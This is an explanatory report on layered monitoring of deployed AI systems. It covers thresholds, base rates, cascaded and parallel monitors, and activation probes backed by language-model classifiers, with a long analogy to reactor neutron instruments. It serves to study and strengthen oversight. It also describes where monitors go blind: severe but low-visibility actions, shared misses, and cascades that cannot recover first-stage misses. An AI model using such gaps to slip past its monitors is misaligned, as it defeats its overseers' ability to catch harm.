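# Layered Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems with Detectors for Mild and Severe Behaviour

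## What a monitor detects, and how thresholds and layers change it

A monitor is any process, automated or human, that examines what a deployed AI system receives, writes and does, and flags the cases that look harmful. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that have learned from large amounts of text to answer questions and write code. Many now also work as agents. A developer connects the model to other software, and the model runs commands, edits files and sends messages over many steps with little supervision. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts a system as deployed once it is at least partly in operation. That definition would include a developer's everyday use of its own unreleased models.

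Testing before release is not enough on its own. *PosteriorBench* (2026), a study of how to search for rare behaviour in language models, starts from the observation that people use a deployed model more often, and with more varied inputs, than its testers did, so behaviour too rare to appear in testing can still appear after release. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 sessions, a test of 10,000 sessions has about a 90% chance of missing it, while a million sessions of ordinary use will produce around ten instances.

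Developers therefore run several monitors at once, including small classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories), language models that review transcripts, and human reviewers. They hope that each monitor will cover a different range of bad behaviour, from mild to severe, with enough overlap for one to catch what another misses. Engineers have long arranged physical instruments this way. Whether it works for AI depends a good deal on what each monitor reads and how the developer combines them.

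### What monitors read, and when

The most obvious evidence for a monitor is the text of the user's prompt and the model's output. Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before or between their answers and actions, and a monitor can read that too. A monitor can also use activations, the numbers a model computes as it produces each word. An activation probe is a small classifier that works on those numbers instead of the text. For an agent, there is further evidence in its tool calls, which are the commands and requests it sends to other software, and in the logs of the network it runs on. Aggregate usage, the pattern across many sessions or accounts, can reveal things that no single session contains, such as a dangerous question split into forty innocent-looking pieces and sent from forty accounts.

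*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) reviews monitors for the perception software in machines such as self-driving cars and surgical robots. It sorts monitors outside the model by whether they read the model's input, internal representation or output. The scheme applies fairly well to language models, although they can also write out reasoning and issue shell commands, which a car's vision system does not do. Any monitor can flag only what its evidence contains. For example, if an agent runs a script that copies a file to an outside server, the transcript a monitor reads may contain only the script's name, while the network log records the connection.

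Some monitors run before anything reaches the user. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide for programmers who build on its Gemini models, describes a filter that makes the whole request fail with an error when it blocks a prompt or a response, and the programmer never receives the blocked content. Tarre's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents reviews sessions after they end, reads both the tool calls and the model's reasoning, and sends suspicious cases to people. A developer can also have staff review logs and usage figures, for example every week, which is slower still.

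The timing of a check limits what a flag can achieve. A check before an action can prevent the harm, but it has to be quick and covers only the session so far. A reviewer an hour later can read the whole session and use a slower, more capable model, but by then the agent may already have deleted the database. A flag can lead to a blocked answer, a question to a human, a suspended account or a log entry that nobody reads. Ferreira and colleagues complain that most of the research they surveyed stops at detection, although safety engineers treat detection and recovery as separate components of a monitor. The practitioners whom Rao and colleagues consulted had the same trouble, and one found it unclear what the plan was after an anomaly was detected.

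### Severity is one thing, visibility another

Severity is how much harm a behaviour does or could do. Visibility is how plainly the behaviour shows in the evidence that a monitor reads. More severe behaviour is not always more visible, though people often assume it is. A user who asks outright for a nerve agent recipe is dangerous and easy to spot, while swearing is easy to spot but nearly harmless. Severe behaviour can also be barely visible, as when a patient user asks one dull question about solvents as the last step in making that same nerve agent, or when an AI agent leaves security software with a small vulnerability that looks like an ordinary coding mistake.

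Google's Gemini filters rate the probability that a text is unsafe as high, medium, low or negligible, and they block on that probability regardless of how severe the harm is. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", though a reader might think the second more severe. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, which covers the version for business customers, describes a second method, now the default there, that also uses a severity score and blocks when either score reaches the chosen level. That should help with a text that is clearly severe but may not be a violation. It helps less with the solvent question, because both scores come from the same innocent words.

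A monitor's detection range is the set of behaviours, by kind, severity and visibility, that it flags reliably. Its blind spots are the classes of harmful behaviour that it usually misses. Two monitors overlap where each can detect the same behaviour on its own. The monitorability of a system is how well an observer can judge its behaviour from the evidence it leaves.

The range of behaviour a monitor detects also depends on its method. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes two old strategies for detecting break-ins on computer networks. Signature detection looks for patterns already listed as bad, and it has difficulty with attacks that nobody has listed. Anomaly detection flags whatever is unusual for a given user or machine. It can catch novel attacks, but a patient attacker can gradually train the system to treat his activities as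 normal. Security researchers proposed combining the two as early as 1988 because they miss different attacks. Ferreira and colleagues add a caution about anomaly detection that applies to chatbots as much as to cars: unusual inputs are often harmless, and familiar ones can still lead to a dangerous error.

### Thresholds, and why most alarms about rare harms are false

Most automated monitors produce a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which a score becomes a flag. A lower threshold detects a wider range of behaviour but also flags more harmless text. Google lets programmers choose settings from "block few" to "block most" for categories such as hate speech and dangerous content. These filters are off by default in its newer models, but a fixed layer of protection against material that endangers children stays on.

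Two rates describe the trade. Recall is the share of truly harmful cases that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test for language models that act as monitors, uses the miss rate, which is simply one minus recall. Its case for keeping both rates low is practical: a missed case escapes, while too many false alarms swamp the people downstream and block useful answers. Neither rate tells a reviewer how far to trust an alarm. For that one needs precision, the share of flags that are correct, and precision depends on how common the harm is:

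precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ [recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose a developer handles a million sessions, of which 100 are harmful. Monitor A has a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 1%. It catches 90 of the harmful sessions but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred of its 10,089 alarms is real. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, the same monitor would have a precision of 99%. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-safety service, therefore reports precision at assumed prevalences of 1%, 5% and 10% as well as on its balanced test sets.

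This is the base-rate fallacy, which Axelsson illustrated with a medical test at the same prevalence. If the test is right 99% of the time and one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. He also considered a small computer installation with a million log records and two break-ins a day. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false-alarm rate of around one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. The share of true alarms depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate. At that same rate, a detector that caught only 70% of break-ins would still have 58% true alarms.

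Axelsson thought that a security officer who kept getting false alarms would soon ignore all alarms. He had no experiments from computer security, so he drew on studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most people stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false. Ninety-nine percent of Monitor A's alarms are false, and reading all of them at five minutes each would take about 840 hours.

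Published tests of language-model monitors often assume that harmful cases are much more common than one in 10,000. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can tell that an agent is heading for an unethical act before it commits one, sets the share of bad cases at 8%. It calls a monitor informative if it misses no more than a quarter of the bad cases and at least 70% of its flags are correct. None of the models tested met both criteria, even though they are fairly lenient when 8% of cases are bad, because a monitor that just meets the first can still meet the second with a false-positive rate of up to 2.8%. If one session in 10,000 were harmful, a monitor with the same miss rate and precision could raise only about one false alarm per 31,000 harmless sessions.

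Few test sets are large enough to confirm a false-positive rate as low as one in 31,000. If a monitor raises no false alarms on 500 harmless examples, its measured precision is 100%, but the usual 95% confidence interval (the method in *SITO*) still allows a false-positive rate of up to about 0.76%, or about 7,600 false alarms in the million sessions. Ruling out a rate above one in 31,000 would take roughly 120,000 harmless examples with no false alarms.

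### One after another, or side by side

A second monitor can reduce either misses or false alarms, depending on how the developer connects it to the first. Suppose monitor B has a recall of 0.80 and the same 1% false-positive rate as monitor A. Assume for now that the two make errors independently, so A missing a case doesn't change the probability that B will miss it too.

In a cascade, B checks only what A has flagged, and an alarm goes out only if B flags it too. Google DeepMind and Anthropic build misuse monitoring along these lines, with probes backed by language models. In a parallel design, both monitors check every session, and a flag from either one raises the alarm. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) explains the same two designs in medicine. In one cascade for detecting latent tuberculosis,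 everyone gets a skin test, and only those who react get a blood test.

| Arrangement | Harmful sessions caught (of 100) | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Sessions B must read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | none |
| Cascade, A then B | 72 | about 100 | 42% | 10,089 |
| A and B in parallel | 98 | about 19,900 | 0.5% | 1,000,000 |

The cascade catches 72 harmful sessions, which is 0.90 × 0.80 of the total. The parallel pair catches 98 because A misses 10% and B misses 20%, so both miss 0.10 × 0.20, or 2%. The cascade gives a reviewer 172 alarms to read, about two working days at five minutes each, while the parallel pair gives nearly 20,000. In the cascade, B, which may be a large and expensive model, also has to look at only 1% of the traffic. A developer who runs both monitors on everything and raises an alarm only when both agree gets the same recall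 as the cascade but uses as much computing as the parallel pair.

The better arrangement depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The parallel pair catches 26 more harmful sessions but raises about 19,800 more false alarms, so, leaving aside the cost of running B, it is the better choice if a missed case is worse than about 760 false alarms. That is a reasonable judgement for help with a biological weapon, but not for rude language. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, made a similar comparison of monitors for GPT-2, a small and old language model, and also found that the best combination changed with the base rate and the relative weight given to misses and false alarms. The weights were assumed and the task was a toy one about names in sentences, so the result supports the method more than any particular setting.

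Lowering the first threshold recovers some of the recall a cascade loses. If A flags 10% of harmless sessions and catches 99 of the 100 harmful ones, the cascade catches 79 instead of 72, with about 1,000 false alarms, and B processes a tenth of the traffic. The cascade cannot catch more than 80, because B would catch only 80 even if A passed it every session. However the monitors' errors overlap, a cascade's recall never exceeds that of its weakest stage, and two monitors run in parallel have at least the recall of the stronger one.

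### When the monitors miss the same cases

The assumption that A and B are independent was generous. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* points out that the medical literature commonly assumes independence because it simplifies the mathematics and because test manufacturers seldom report how their products' results depend on one another. Suppose that the 80 harmful sessions B can catch are all among the 90 that A catches. The parallel pair then catches the same 90 as A alone, but still raises twice as many false alarms.

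Between that case and independence lies a continuous range, and one extra term describes it. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for an intestinal disease in sheep, gives the formulas. With *a* and *b* for the two recalls, and *c* for the covariance, meaning the share of harmful cases that both monitors catch minus the share that independence would predict:

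cascade recall = *ab* + *c*

parallel recall = 1 − [(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) + *c*]

If the monitors' errors are independent, *c* is zero, and recall is 0.72 for the cascade and 0.98 for the parallel pair. If they are completely nested, *c* is 0.08, and the recalls are 0.80 and 0.90. Shared misses raise the cascade's recall by as much as they lower the parallel pair's, so the two recalls always add up to 1.70. If a developer reports that a cascade lost little recall at its second stage, the reason may therefore be that both monitors miss the same cases.

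A cascade also raises more false alarms when its detectors tend to err on the same harmless sessions. Stryhn, Lind and colleagues (2000) showed in *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases* that serial testing is less specific than independence would suggest when the tests tend to err on the same healthy animals. In the running example, the cascade raises only 100 false alarms if B clears 99% of the harmless sessions that A flags. But those sessions are unusual ones, such as crime novels and toxicology homework, and B may well flag them too. If B clears only 90% of them, the reviewer gets 1,000 false alarms.

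Two monitors can also tend to miss different cases, which is what a designer of parallel monitors should want. A PCR test for the coronavirus detects the virus itself, while an antibody test detects the body's response, which can take weeks to develop. By then the PCR test is likely to be negative again, so each test catches patients the other would miss. If A and B never missed the same session, the parallel pair would catch all 100. The obvious way to look for such a pair among AI monitors is to have them read different evidence, such as activations for one and network logs for the other. This does not guarantee that they will miss different cases, but monitors that read similar evidence are likely to share misses. For example, seven monitors all missed some of the same mildly worded harmful requests.

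A cascade saves computing and human attention, but it cannot recover what its first stage drops. Fanshawe and colleagues note that in clinical testing, a false negative on the first test prevents the second from being run. Only monitors that each see every case give redundant detection. If a software update leaves A silent, the cascade catches nothing, whereas the parallel pair still catches B's 80, even if B had previously added no coverage. This protection is lost in a common-cause failure, such as a lost data feed that disables both monitors at once.

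### Measuring recall after release

This arithmetic assumes a known total of 100 harmful sessions, but in deployment nobody knows the total. A developer can measure precision by having people check the flagged sessions, but the records don't show which unflagged sessions were harmful. A cascade makes the problem worse because the second monitor never sees the sessions that the first one didn't flag. Fanshawe and colleagues warn that estimates from such a sequence are in general biased unless the analyst corrects for the sequential design. Harmful sessions are also too rare for the natural remedy, checking a random sample of unflagged sessions, to work. Monitor A leaves 10 harmful sessions among some 990,000 unflagged ones, so a sample of 10,000 would contain an average of 0.1 harmful sessions.

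The practitioners in the NIST report describe much the same situation. Its evidence comes from three workshops in April and May 2025, with more than 250 participants, and from a review of 87 papers. Rao and colleagues found that monitoring after deployment has no trusted standards or guidelines, and that even what to measure is uncertain. Participants wanted baselines, and thresholds of deviation from them that would trigger a review. They also lacked reliable "ground truth", the correct labels used to score a monitor. One paper in the review describes such labels as often delayed, costly or unavailable. How often to monitor, and how to divide the work between automated checks and people, remained open questions. The report records opinion and contains no measurements of its own. Its literature search stopped in June 2025, so it leaves out whatever developers have published about their own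 monitors since. Its findings do explain why two developers' recall figures, which are based on different harms, units and test sets, are so hard to compare.

In practice, developers measure recall by writing or generating harmful sessions, mixing them with harmless ones, and counting how many of the harmful sessions the monitors flag. The resulting figure covers only the harms and wording that the developers thought to include.

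## Neutron instruments in a nuclear reactor, with three overlapping ranges

Nuclear engineers face an easier version of this problem, because several of their instruments measure the same quantity, neutron flux, and they can work out its true value in another way. Neutron flux is the number of neutrons that cross a given area each second. A pressurised-water reactor holds uranium fuel in water at a pressure high enough to prevent boiling. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases heat and a few neutrons, some of which split other nuclei in a chain reaction, so the flux rises and falls with the reactor's power. Operators start the reactor by drawing out control rods, which absorb neutrons. Dropping the rods back in stops the chain reaction.

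*Survey of neutron flux sensors for monitoring advanced reactor concepts* (Tsai, 2024) reports that neutron flux typically rises through about 12 decades, or factors of ten, between shutdown and full power. Most plants divide this span among three sets of detectors. The *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a training text from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes one such arrangement. All the detectors in this arrangement stand outside the reactor vessel, in wells in the concrete shield, and respond to neutrons that leak out of the core. The leakage is proportional to the flux inside the core, and detectors are much easier to maintain outside the core than inside it.

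| Range | Channels | Detector | Span and scale | Limit at the low end | Limit at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 2 | Boron trifluoride counter | 1 to 1,000,000 counts per second, logarithmic | Few neutron pulses among many gamma pulses | Pulses run together, and high currents damage the detector |
| Intermediate | 2 | Compensated ion chamber | 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻³ amperes, logarithmic | Leakage current and leftover gamma current hide the signal | Reads past full power, but too coarsely for fine control |
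| Power | 4 | Uncompensated ion chamber | 0 to 120% of full power, linear | Gamma rays distort a reading already close to zero | Saturation, which a current limit in the power supply prevents |

The three ranges cover six, eight and about two decades of neutron flux, which add up to about 16. The flux spans only 12 decades, so the ranges overlap by about four decades in total.

### How each detector works, and where it stops working

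Neutrons carry no electric charge, so they leave no direct trace in a gas-filled detector, and designers add boron to make them detectable. A boron nucleus that absorbs a neutron breaks into two charged fragments, which knock electrons off the surrounding gas atoms. In the source range, the detector produces a separate pulse for each absorption, and the electronics count the pulses. Gamma rays, the penetrating radiation that used fuel gives off, produce smaller pulses, so a circuit discards every pulse below a set height. Separating the two is hardest soon after a long run at power, when the fuel emits a great deal of gamma radiation and very few neutrons.

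At high flux the pulses arrive before earlier ones have died away, and the counter can no longer tell them apart. The intermediate range avoids this by measuring the average electric current from the detector. A current, however, includes the contribution of the gamma rays. The detector deals with that by having two chambers in one case, of which only the first contains boron, wired so that their currents oppose each other:

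(neutron current + gamma current) − gamma current = neutron current

The cancellation is not exact. Designers normally leave the chamber slightly undercompensated, so it reads a little high. At very low flux, the remaining gamma current and the detector system's small leakage current together hide the neutron signal.

Intermediate-range detectors can read up to about 200% of full power, but Tsai explains that a separate set of power-range detectors is useful because they are simpler and have less to go wrong. They don't need to subtract the gamma signal, because at high power neutrons dominate and the gamma radiation is itself proportional to power. Their linear scale also makes small changes near full power easier to see. A rise from 100% to 109% of full power covers 7.5% of the power-range scale, but less than half a percent of an eight-decade logarithmic scale.

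A single detector could cover much more of the span. Fission chambers, which use uranium where the others use boron, can switch between counting pulses and measuring current. Tsai reports that plants typically add such wide-range detectors to provide extra data and help recalibrate the other detectors. The number of channels also varies. The *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report*, for another pressurised-water design, shows three source-range detectors, four intermediate-range detectors and eight power-range detectors.

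### A start-up, step by step

Each range has its own trip, which shuts down the reactor automatically when the reading passes a set level. During a start-up, the operators have to switch off the lower trips one by one so that the reactor can reach full power. The design lets them switch off each trip only once the next range is working.

When the reactor is shut down, only the source range gives a useful reading. One loudspeaker in the control room and another near the reactor beep at a rate proportional to the neutron count. An alarm sounds if the count rises to about ten times its steady shutdown level, and the operators block this alarm when they begin a start-up.

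As operators withdraw the control rods, the source-range count rate rises. At roughly 1,000 counts per second, the intermediate-range meters come on scale. The NRC manual requires the two ranges to overlap by one decade, a factor of ten, before operators switch to the intermediate range, so at least one of the two intermediate channels must reach 10⁻¹⁰ amperes, a decade above the bottom of its scale. The source range then reads about 25,000 counts per second, still below its trip setting of 100,000. A signal called P-6 now allows the operators to block the source-range trip with two switches on the control board. This also cuts the high voltage to the source-range detectors, because the currents at higher flux would damage them.

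Before blocking a trip, operators need to see that the next range is working. One range reads in counts and the other in amperes, but both readings are proportional to flux, so if one rises tenfold the other should as well. A recorder in the control room can plot any two of the eight channels together, which makes the comparison easy.

If the operators do nothing, the reactor trips at 100,000 counts per second. It also trips there if both intermediate channels are dead, because P-6 never appears. The wiring therefore enforces most of the overlap requirement, but a falsely high reading on one intermediate channel would be enough to produce P-6 too early. Comparing the channels by eye protects against this.

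The handover from the intermediate range to the power range follows the same pattern. An intermediate-range trip and a low power-range trip are both set at the equivalent of 25% power, and at 20% the intermediate range also prevents the operators from withdrawing the rods further. When at least two of the four power-range channels read 10%, a second signal, P-10, allows the operators to block all three limits. P-10 also prevents anyone from switching the source-range detectors back on. The remaining limits on power level are a stop on rod withdrawal at 103% and a trip at 109% that nobody can block.

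Operators must act deliberately to remove protection, but it returns automatically as power falls. The source-range trip comes back when both intermediate channels drop below the P-6 setting. If undercompensation left enough gamma current to hold even one intermediate channel above the setting after a shutdown, the source range would stay off until an operator switched it on by hand.

Some designs rely less on the lowest range. Integrated Publishing's *Source Range Nuclear Instrumentation*, a page from a training handbook, says source-range instruments normally have no protective function because of their inherent limitations. In such a plant, the source range would inform the operators but not trip the reactor.

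### Why the rate appears beside the level

The control board shows how fast the flux is changing as well as its level. The start-up rate is the number of decades per minute:

start-up rate = log₁₀(flux at the end of a minute ÷ flux at its start)

The Westinghouse meters run from −0.5 to 5 decades per minute. The level alone does not tell an operator how much time is left before a trip. When P-6 appears, for example, the source range is about 0.6 of a decade below its trip. The reactor would reach the trip in 36 seconds at one decade per minute, and in about seven seconds at five decades per minute.

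The rate is also less sensitive to calibration errors. If a detector reads 20% low at every level, the error appears in both terms of the ratio and cancels. A source-range channel and an intermediate-range channel should therefore show the same start-up rate in the overlap, even if neither is perfectly calibrated for level.

At high power, a sudden change can reveal a fault well before the power level is dangerous. A rise of 5% of full power within two seconds suggests that a control rod has been ejected, while an equally fast fall suggests one or more rods have dropped into the core. Either change trips the reactor, and operators cannot block these trips at any power.

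### Voting among channels

Several channels in the same range guard against the failure of one. The voting rule sets how many must agree before the system acts. For illustration, the table assumes that each channel has a 1% chance of not responding when it should and a 1% chance of responding when it shouldn't, and that the channels fail independently.

| Rule | Where the Westinghouse design uses it | Chance of missing a real event | Chance of a false response |
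|---|---|---|---|
| One of two | P-6 and the intermediate-range rod stop | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 |
| One of four | Rod stop at 103% power | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 25 |
| Two of four | P-10 and the power-range trips | 4 in 1 million | 1 in 1,700 |

One of two and one of four are parallel designs, while two of four trades some sensitivity for far fewer false responses. These choices fit the consequences of an error, because a false rod stop only delays a power increase, whereas a false trip shuts down a power station.

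These figures assume that the channels fail independently, and the designers designed the system with that in mind. The four power-range channels have separate electricity supplies and separate racks, so that one failure cannot disable them all. The test equipment can only add to a detector's signal, so a technician can't accidentally push a channel below its true reading and take it out of the vote. The vote would then need two of the three remaining channels instead of two of four.

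A comparison circuit raises an alarm if the highest and lowest power-range channels differ by more than 2% of full power. The four detectors stand around the core at 90-degree intervals, so the difference may mean that the core is producing more power on one side. It may also mean that one channel has drifted. Operators have to find out which, and the separate readings from the upper and lower detectors help.

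### Off the scale at Chernobyl

When a meter reads the top of its scale, the true value may be higher, and someone who sees only the number can easily miss that. The best-known example comes from the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986, though the instruments were dose meters, which measure radiation reaching people, rather than the reactor's neutron detectors.

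*Actual radiation levels on Chernobyl Nuclear Plant*, a brief account of the first days, puts the level in the worst parts of the building at an estimated 5.6 roentgens per second, or more than 20,000 per hour. One meter that could read up to 1,000 roentgens per second was buried when part of the building collapsed, and another failed when someone turned it on. Most of the others could read no higher than 0.001 roentgens per second, or 3.6 per hour, so the crew could tell only that the true level was higher. The estimated level in the worst places was about 5,600 times that limit. A person there would receive 500 roentgens, roughly a lethal dose, in about 90 seconds, compared with almost six days at 3.6 roentgens per hour.

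In the popular version of the story, managers took 3.6 roentgens per hour for the actual radiation level. That is harder to confirm than the limit of the meters. *Deaths due to radiation exposure during Chernobyl Disaster*, a university teaching page, also gives 3.6 as that limit. The mistake would have been easy to make. An official Soviet report of 1 May 1986 by Produnov and Yeremin gives levels of up to 1,000 microroentgens per second in the disaster zone, which equals 3.6 roentgens per hour. A reader who saw only that figure could not know whether it was a measurement or the end of a scale. The match may be a coincidence, because the report also gives 200 to 300 roentgens per hour above the reactor, so somebody had an instrument with a higher range.

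The ordinary meters' range also ended six decades below the top of the high-range meters' scale, so when the high-range meters failed, most of the crew had no instrument that could replace them.

A saturated instrument can give a falsely low reading instead of sticking at its maximum. According to the teaching page, a Geiger counter in very strong radiation locks up and stops registering separate decays. Power-range detectors have a similar problem, according to the NRC manual. During an extreme surge in power, their reading could fall off the bottom of the scale, falsely suggesting that the reactor was at low power. The power supply limits the current to prevent this.

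### Steam voids at Three Mile Island

At Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, the neutron detectors stayed within their range, but the relation between flux and reading changed. On 28 March 1979 the control rods dropped into the plant's second reactor and stopped the chain reaction within seconds. A relief valve then stuck open, and cooling water drained away for more than two hours. About 20 minutes into the accident, the neutron count was higher than normal. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that this was a sign of steam bubbles forcing water away from the fuel, and that the operators did not recognise it. They were also dealing with many other signals, including about a hundred alarms in the first minutes.

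Over the next few hours the source-range reading swung up and down by factors of 10 to 100. Carew, Diamond and Eridon, in *Analysis of the TMI-2 Source Range Detector Response*, believed the detectors were working normally. Their calculations pointed to the downcomer, the ring-shaped gap inside the vessel wall through which water flows down before it enters the core. They thought it unlikely that the swings came from a chain reaction close to restarting, because the core would have had to stay within 1% of the restarting point while conditions in it were changing greatly.

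Water in that gap absorbs or slows most of the neutrons on their way to the detectors. If *S* is the strength of the neutron source in the core, *t* the thickness of water and Σ the rate at which water removes fast neutrons, the reading is roughly proportional to

*S* × e^(−Σ*t*)

With Σ at 0.17 per centimetre, emptying the 27.4 centimetres of water in the model's downcomer multiplies the reading by about 105. Steam in the core, even together with the narrower water gap beside it, could not account for a factor of 10.

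The sequence of events fits this explanation. The reading rose sharply when operators switched off the last main coolant pumps, then fell when they increased the emergency water supply and again when they briefly restarted a pump. Carew and colleagues used a one-dimensional model and did not know the exact conditions in the reactor, so the individual factors are approximate. Their general result is that losing all the water from the core would have cut the neutron source there to about a fifth but increased the detector readings.

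A second source-range detector would not have exposed the error, because neutrons from the core would also have reached it through the downcomer. This is a common-cause failure in which every instrument works correctly. *Determination of the coolant and core status during the TMI-2 accident*, a study from Pennsylvania State University, found that the readings still contained information about the coolant and the core, but to use it, the operators would have had to interpret them as indications of water level.

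### What the scheme depends on

The three ranges work together because they all measure one quantity, neutron flux, on a single scale from low to high. In every normal start-up, the flux has to rise through the source and intermediate ranges before the reactor reaches full power, so it passes through both overlaps.

Engineers also need to know how each detector responds, which depends on its position and age as well as its electronics. If maintenance staff move the well that holds a detector and don't push it all the way back, the power reading will be wrong. Tsai adds that neutrons gradually use up the boron or uranium in a detector, so its signal weakens with age and it needs recalibration or replacement.

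Where two ranges overlap, operators can check one instrument against the other. Pulse counting and current measurement have different weaknesses, so a fault in one is unlikely to produce a matching error in the other. But the source-range and intermediate-range detectors stand in the same wells. Anything that changes the neutrons' path from the core can affect both, and in that case their agreement is weak evidence that either reading is right.

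Two channels can also agree when both are wrong, so operators need a reference from outside the set. For the power range, they calculate the plant's heat output from measurements on the steam side, then adjust the channels to match. Small fission chambers that travel through the core measure how the power is distributed, and the NRC lists calibrating the detectors outside the core as one of their uses. A neutron source in the core maintains a small flux even during shutdown, so a source-range channel that reads zero is probably broken.

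## Misuse monitoring at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, where probes are backed by language models

The misuse monitors at Google DeepMind and Anthropic are two-stage cascades. Both stages look for the same harm, whereas in a reactor one set of detectors takes over where another reaches the end of its scale. An activation probe scores every request, and a language model, which is slower and usually more accurate, judges only the requests that the probe passes on. How well the cascade works therefore depends heavily on how many requests the developer lets through to the second stage.

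### How a probe works, and why it is cheap

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes a separate list of activations for every token. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per token in each. The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, has one weight for every number it reads:

probability of harm = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

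Here *x* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant. The sum in brackets is the raw score, and σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1.

To train the probe, a developer collects texts labelled harmful or harmless, runs them through the model and records the activations. A standard optimisation procedure then adjusts the probe's weights, but not the model's, until the probe's probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. Because the probe's weights fit one model's activations, the developer has to train a new probe for each new model.

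A prompt may contain thousands of tokens, each with its own score, and the probe has to reduce these scores to one. It can take the average, the highest score, or the highest average over any short run of tokens. An attention probe learns a second list of weights, which sets how much each token counts.

Probes need little extra computation because they use activations the model already computes to answer. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, count about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token for an attention probe on one layer. A separate language model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) needs about 16 billion, a million times as many. A probe that reads every layer needs more operations than one that reads a single layer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*,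 estimate about 377,000 per token for Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, against 8 billion for a small language model. McKenzie and colleagues list more and wider layers for the same Gemma model, which would raise the probe's figure to about 670,000, but the small language model would still need some 12,000 times as many. Only someone who runs the model and can read its activations can save computation this way.

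Anthropic's probe has a further difficulty, because it must judge an answer while the model is still writing it. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, and a harmful exchange often starts with harmless text. If every token simply took the label of its exchange, the probe would learn to be unsure about innocent openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the training error at each token *t* by

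*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ) ÷ (sum of exp(*z*) over all tokens)

where *z*ₜ is the average raw score over the last 16 tokens. Tokens with low scores count for almost nothing, so the probe can rate a harmless opening as harmless without penalty. A confident alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange counts heavily. The averaging prevents a single odd token from setting off an alarm. In tests on recorded attacks, each change reduced the share that got through, and the two together worked best.

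### From the probe's score to a verdict

Suppose a user asks Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, a question about chemistry. As the model writes its reply, the probe scores each token and keeps a running average. If the average stays below the escalation threshold, nothing else happens. If it rises above the threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, which Anthropic made by training its smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 for the task. The system then combines the two raw scores:

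final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the final score passes a second threshold, the system blocks the rest of the reply. When the classifier rates an exchange as harmless, its score prevents a block only if it is low enough to outweigh the probe's. Suppose the threshold is zero and the probe's score is 2. A classifier score of −3 gives a final score of −0.25, and the user gets an answer. A classifier score of −2 also indicates a harmless exchange, but the final score is 0.2 and the system blocks the reply.

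Anthropic ran this system on real traffic in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, a trial that records what a system would have done. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. At those rates, out of a million exchanges, the probe would escalate about 55,000 and the system would refuse 500, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of what the probe sent it.

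The expected cost of a cascade is each stage's cost multiplied by the share of traffic that reaches it. For two stages,

expected cost per request = *c*₁ + *p* × *c*₂

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of the stages and *p* is the share that the first stage escalates. The table applies this to the two cascades that Cunningham and colleagues built, taking the cost of the second-stage classifier as 1.

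| First stage | Its cost | Share escalated | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the classifier reads everything | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Small language model | 0.33 | 10% | 0.43 |
| Activation probe | Almost 0 | 5.5% | 0.055 |

When the first stage is a small language model, it accounts for 77% of the cost because it has to read everything. Replacing it with a probe makes the cascade about eight times cheaper, which matches the saving the paper reports. Nearly all the remaining cost then depends on *p*. Since real misuse is rare, *p* is almost the same as the probe's false-positive rate, and every reduction in the escalation threshold directly raises the cost.

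### Evidence that probes and language models make different errors

McKenzie and colleagues built a probe to detect high-stakes interactions, which are conversations where a model's output could have serious real-world consequences. These include ordinary medical and financial questions as well as misuse. They trained the probe on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, using about 8,000 examples written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. They tested it on six collections of text from other sources, including medical transcripts and prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o also labelled the test texts, and by its labels half of each collection was high-stakes. The team checked some of the labels by hand and found good agreement.

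Given a random high-stakes text and a random low-stakes text, the probe scored the high-stakes one higher about 92% of the time, roughly matching language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. It did less well at a strict threshold with a false-positive rate of 1%, catching 43% of the high-stakes texts, while the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither probes nor most of the language models could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. They suggest that a first stage could run at a false-positive rate of 20–40%, where recall is much higher. By the cost formula, however, the second stage would then have to read 20–40% of the traffic, several times Anthropic's share.

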